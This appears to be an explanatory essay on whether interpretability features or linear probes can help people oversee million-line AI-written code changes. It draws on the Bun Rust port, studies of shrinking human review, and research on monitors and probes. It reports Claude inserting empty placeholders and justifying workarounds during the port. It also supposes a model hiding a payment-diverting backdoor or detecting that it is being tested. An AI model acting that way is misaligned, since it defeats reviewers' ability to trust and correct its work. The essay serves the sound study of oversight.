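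Huang and colleagues used a more controlled intervention. To test a neuron labelled "years", a researcher can ask the model to complete "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's value with the one it has for a different year, and check whether the answer changes to match. They found little or no evidence that the neurons they tested affected such tasks in the way their labels implied. A label that fails this test is a poor guide to what the model will do, though it may still accurately describe the neuron's inputs.

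A researcher could switch off feature A/1/1544 and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting Base64. If the label is correct, predictions should get worse mainly for strings that encode ASCII text and hardly at all for strings that encode photographs. This would be good evidence, but the researcher would need the decoder again to sort the strings.

Outside facts are the most convincing check where they exist, because they don't depend on what any language model believes. How far they reach varies with the kind of feature:

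- **Codes and formats.** A program can give the answer for Base64, and usually for anything else with a published specification.
- **Recorded facts.** A reviewer can look up a chemical element, a court case or a protein family, although the gaps in the protein database Swiss-Prot show that the reference may be wrong when the feature is right.
- **Several specialisms combined.** A reviewer could test the invented label about COBOL programs and Danish tax law without reading COBOL. She could run each program on sample incomes and compare its results with a trusted tax calculator.
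- **Disputed concepts.** Experts can disagree about whether a passage is deceptive or merely tactful, so no program or reference book can settle the label.
- **Patterns that nobody has described.** No reference exists, but a reviewer can still test a precise rule, such as the one about every fourth Base64 character, by writing new text that follows it and text that breaks it. She would learn whether the rule predicts the feature's activity, but not why the model tracks it or whether it matters.

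For a large class of features, including many that require rare knowledge to label, a label can be checked by someone who could not have written it. The label has to be precise enough to be wrong, and the test has to include cases that someone with a rival explanation would choose. Routine scoring often leaves out such cases, and a label can score well even when it is too vague to be wrong.

### A test with planted features

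An experiment with planted features could measure how much easier it is to check a label than to find one. Researchers would need a model with a feature whose correct label they know but the checkers do not. They could invent warehouse codes in which a vowel in third place means the goods need refrigeration. They could then write many documents that follow this rule without stating it, and train a small model on them. Learning the rule would help the model predict the next word.

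The experiment could run as follows:

1. Use the rule to find a feature that tracks it, and confirm by switching the feature off that the model uses it.
2. Prepare several labels for the feature: the correct one, a broad one such as "warehouse codes", a plausible false one, and one written by a model with instructions to mislead.
3. Give the labels to two groups of checkers, one that knows the rule and one that does not. Let both run any text they like through the model.
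4. Compare how often each group accepts the correct label and rejects the others.
5. Repeat with automated scorers, some from the same model family as the explainer and some from different developers.

If the group without the rule did nearly as well as the group with it, checking a label would be easier than finding one for this kind of feature. If the group without the rule rejected the false label but accepted the broad one, checkers could catch errors but not omissions. Asking another group to write the label from scratch would show how hard it is to find. Researchers should also plant rules of different difficulty, because every group would do well on an easy rule.

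The model might not represent the rule as a single feature, and the researchers would then have to start again with another rule or dictionary. Heap and colleagues did something similar but much simpler, using artificial data built from known features. Their autoencoders recovered those features almost perfectly when they had enough units and a suitable penalty on activity. But the data did not come from a language model, and nobody had to judge a label. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full experiment with people who lack the relevant knowledge.

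## Whether a million-line code change can be reviewed through features

Even if every label in a dictionary were correct, nobody could read all the features behind a million-line change. Fewer than 300 features are active on an average token of Claude 3 Sonnet. At ten tokens per line, a million lines could involve up to 3 billion activations. The second disagreement is over whether using such a large output safely requires reading its features at all.

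Patel asked Bricken what would convince him that a million-line pull request was fine, about 17 minutes before asking whether anyone could decode the features behind one. Bricken said that a reviewer could check whether features for deceptive or malicious behaviour had been active. Only those features would need labels, and most people understand the concepts. Douglas later replied "small CLs please", which avoids interpretability altogether. A CL, or changelist, is Google's term for a pull request.

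### A million lines in 11 days

Million-line code changes were hypothetical in 2024, but Jarred Sumner merged one in May 2026. He created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the change added 1,009,272. The work took 11 days, with Sumner supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

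At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far more than Sumner could read. He relied mainly on three other checks:

- **Review by other copies of Claude.** One copy translated a file and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers did not see the first copy's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume that the code was wrong.
- **The Rust compiler.** It rejects many memory errors that Zig allows. At one stage it reported about 16,000 errors, which Claude then worked through.
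- **Bun's existing tests.** These are written in TypeScript, so they could run on both versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner merged the change after every test passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted.

Sumner also read a lot of the Rust code alongside the Zig original, and checked that the reviewing copies were catching real differences. When something went wrong, he usually changed the instructions instead of the code. For example, Claude began putting empty placeholders in place of functions that would not compile, and writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

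By July, he knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One involved an assertion, a line that checks a condition while the program runs. Bun's Zig assertion always ran the code inside it, but the Rust compiler leaves its version out of finished builds. The code inside this assertion also updated some data, so the program worked in test builds but failed in finished ones.

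After the merge, the team put the code through 11 rounds of automated security review. They also ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times on generated inputs, which led to about 15 more fixes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the program.

Sumner works for the company that sells the model, and he counted the faults before Bun's first stable release in Rust. Even so, his account is good evidence that people can use a million lines of machine-written code without reading any features, since it describes no use of interpretability. But a translation is unusually easy to check because there is an original to compare it with. For a million lines that do something new, someone would have to write many of the tests from scratch. If the same model wrote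 both the code and the tests, both could reflect the same misinterpretation of the task.

### Small changes, but too many of them

Dividing the work into small pieces does not make it slower to produce or faster to read. Sumner's port had 6,502 commits, or saved steps, not counting merges. The busiest hour had 695, about one every five seconds. None of the code worked when Claude first wrote it, so a reviewer could not have tested the early pieces one at a time. Sumner considered a gradual port but rejected it because it would have required temporary code.

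*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company where code changes stayed small but grew in number. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, the average developer was writing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 before the announcement, and about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written.

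The typical pull request was still only 61 lines long, compared with 35 before. But the total number had roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing had grown by only half, and review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
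| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures are coarse and miss outages, security flaws and code that is hard to maintain. The company was keen on AI and set no limits on its use, so other companies may have seen smaller changes.

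Open-source projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. The rate fell below 30% for what the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once. Even in early 2024, before such agents were in use, only about half of these contributors' pull requests had reviews.

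Douglas's suggestion makes each change easier to understand, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of reading. A million lines split into 61-line pull requests would make about 16,400 of them. Assuming ten minutes per review, they would take about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. A reviewer could also approve every piece and miss a fault that appears only when several of them run together.

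### Results that few people can read

The lack of expertise that Patel asks about is clearer in mathematics than in the Bun port, which was large but readable to any programmer who knew the two languages. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most produced by an unreleased model using a fixed procedure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems. The average result took about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro's standards.

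Even specialists had trouble with some of the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory, and considered seven relevant. Only one had a machine-checked proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

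A machine-checked proof is written in a language such as Lean, and a computer verifies every step. Someone who couldn't have found or even followed the proof can then rely on the result if she understands the statement it proves. This is an extreme case of checking being easier than finding. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of main results have such a proof.

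The rest depend on human readers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the three were withdrawn because a sign error broke a central argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

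Machine checking also has a weak point, because the formal proof may not match what people think it proves. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument. A reader who studied the paper would therefore not have studied the proof that the computer checked.

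A formal proof can show that a program meets a specification, but someone still has to read the specification and decide whether it describes what the users want. For a million-line program, the specification could also be long and hard to read.

### Checking for fifty features

Bricken's suggestion would leave most of the output unread. A reviewer would monitor a short list of features, such as those for deception, sabotage or security flaws, and look only at passages where one of them was active. The amount of work depends mainly on how often these features are active for no good reason. Here is an estimate with assumed figures:

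1. A million lines at 10 tokens each make 10 million tokens.
2. Each monitored feature is falsely active once in every 100,000 tokens, or 100 times in the whole change.
3. With 50 monitored features, there are 50 × 100 = 5,000 false flags.
4. At five minutes each, they take 25,000 minutes, or about 417 hours, to read.

That is more than ten weeks of full-time work, but much less than the 2,700 hours needed to read the code. The estimate depends heavily on the false-activation rate. One false activation per million tokens would reduce the work to about 42 hours, while one per 10,000 would raise it to more than two years at 2,000 hours a year.

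Code about security could easily raise the rate, because some of the features that Templeton and colleagues found also respond to discussion of insecure code. Sumner's main reason for the port was to eliminate memory errors, so Claude's working notes and code comments presumably mentioned them often. A monitor based on a feature for such errors might have been triggered through much of the project, even where the code was sound.

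The reviewer could save time by grouping similar flags and reading one from each group, or by having a second language model examine every flag first and dismiss the obvious mistakes. The table compares these methods for a change that contains one harmful passage. The assumptions are that the passage has an 80% chance of activating a monitored feature, that each group contains 20 flags, and that the second model dismisses 95% of false flags and 10% of real ones.

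| Method | Flags to read | Hours | Chance that she reads the harmful passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every flag | 5,000 | 417 | 80% |
| Read one flag per group | 250 | 21 | 4% |
| Have a model examine the flags first | 250 | 21 | 72% |

Both methods save the same amount of time, but grouping is much riskier here. If the harmful passage is in a group with 19 false alarms, a reviewer who reads one flag at random has a 1 in 20 chance of seeing it. Grouping works better when the flags in a group share a cause, such as a licence notice that appears at the top of every file. The 72% figure for the second model assumes that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the features. If the second model shares a blind spot with whatever wrote the code, the true figure could be much lower.

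These estimates also assume that the monitored features are the right ones. Patel asked Bricken whether finding a deception feature would mean finding everything in the model that could cause deception, or only one instance. Bricken answered that researchers can switch off any part of a model as often as they like, so they can gradually work out which circuits are involved and which serve as backups. That is possible in principle, but researchers would have to do it for each of the 50 features in every new model.

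### Features compared with probes

To detect a property chosen in advance, a reviewer doesn't need a sparse autoencoder. She can use a linear probe, which calculates

score = w·x + b

from the model's activations *x*. The direction *w* and the constant *b* come from training on examples that people have marked as having the property or not.

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, March 2025) compared probes with sparse autoencoders for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request that were not in their training data. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse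 than the probe on new kinds of request.

Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations also did worse on new kinds of request than probes trained on the original activations. This suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information, which better feature labels could not restore. After these results, the team gave work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested a much wider range of properties in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also from 2025. They used 113 classification tasks, especially under difficult conditions where dictionary features seemed most likely to help, such as having very few examples or many mislabeled ones. Features outperformed other methods on some tasks, but when a researcher picked the most promising method for each task, having features among the options did not improve overall performance.

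Few studies have looked at code specifically. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Tahimic and Cheng found directions that reliably predicted when a model's code was incorrect. Using such directions to correct the model was less successful, because it fixed some errors but also broke some correct code. Such predictions could help a reviewer choose which files to read first. The experiments used short programming problems with known answers, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to large programs.

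Length causes problems for probes too. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (January 2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that probes for misuse in cyberattacks performed badly when moved from short texts to long ones. New designs helped with length, but the probes also needed varied training data to work well more broadly. The best balance of accuracy and cost came from combining a probe with a language model as a second check, much like the last row of the table above. Google has used probes of this kind in Gemini.

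These results support the idea behind Bricken's suggestion, that a monitor can check a model's internals for a known danger. They also weaken the case for using features, because such monitors often work better without a dictionary. But a probe still requires expertise, to label the training examples rather than the features. To train one to recognise programs that misapply a Danish tax rule, someone would have to collect such programs and label them correctly.

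### Choosing the questions in advance

Google DeepMind's team turned this approach into a general position in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues argue that fully reverse-engineering models should no longer be researchers' main goal. They recommend starting from a concrete safety problem, measuring progress on a task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest method first. They still support exploratory research, but with time limits and regular checks that it is leading to something useful.

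A reviewer who took this view would first list what could go wrong with the million-line change. The code might send data to an outsider, weaken a security check, or pass a test by detecting that it is being tested. She would then find the best available detector for each problem, whether a probe, a test or another model, and leave the rest of the model's activity unlabelled. The feature for Base64-encoded ASCII text would matter only if detecting one of these problems depended on it.

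This makes rare knowledge a much smaller problem if the list is complete. But Patel had also asked whether people could understand the bad outcome at all, and a list of human concerns can't include one that nobody has thought of. Dictionaries don't require such a list. In the 2025 paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept the negative results for known concepts but argue that these don't count against using dictionaries for discovery.

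Such discoveries have happened. Bricken's team found encoded ASCII text without setting out to look for it, and the NLA explanations of Claude's unexpected replies in Russian led to a cause that nobody had suspected. In both cases, a person still had to recognise what the tool had found. Using a dictionary for discovery therefore still requires people who know enough to recognise the features, although perhaps for hundreds of surprising features rather than millions.

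Researchers can also use the two approaches in sequence. They could study a model with unsupervised methods before its release, when they have weeks to consult specialists, and train a probe for anything worrying they find. The reviewer of a change would then need only those probes, though she could still miss a danger that first appears in that change.

### Checking the code or the model's reasons

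Tests, formal proofs and reviews by other models check the code, while features and probes give evidence about the model that wrote it. For many purposes, checking the code is enough. If a sorting function returns the right order for every possible input, the model's reasons for writing it that way don't matter.

The reasons matter more when the checks are incomplete. Suppose a model adds a payment function that works correctly until a certain date and then sends a small share of each payment to another account. Ordinary tests would miss this unless one used a later date. A formal proof would catch it only if the specification covered where all the money goes. Another model might notice it by reading the code, as Claude's reviewing copies noticed memory errors in the Bun port. A probe for concealment could help because it doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right date, although the model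 might have learned to hide things in a way the probe's training examples didn't cover.

Honest mistakes may be harder to detect through features than deliberate deception. When Claude translated the Zig assertion into its Rust counterpart, it presumably did not represent the result as an error, let alone as a deception. Features for malice would have been inactive, and even a probe for incorrect code might have missed the mistake. Running the finished build could reveal it without any information about the model's internal activity.

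To use features or probes, a reviewer also needs access to the model's activations, which developers of commercial models generally don't provide. The company that He and colleagues studied bought its programming tools from outside suppliers, so its reviewers would not normally have been able to run the check that Bricken proposed. They would have needed the supplier to run it, or an open model whose activations they could record themselves.
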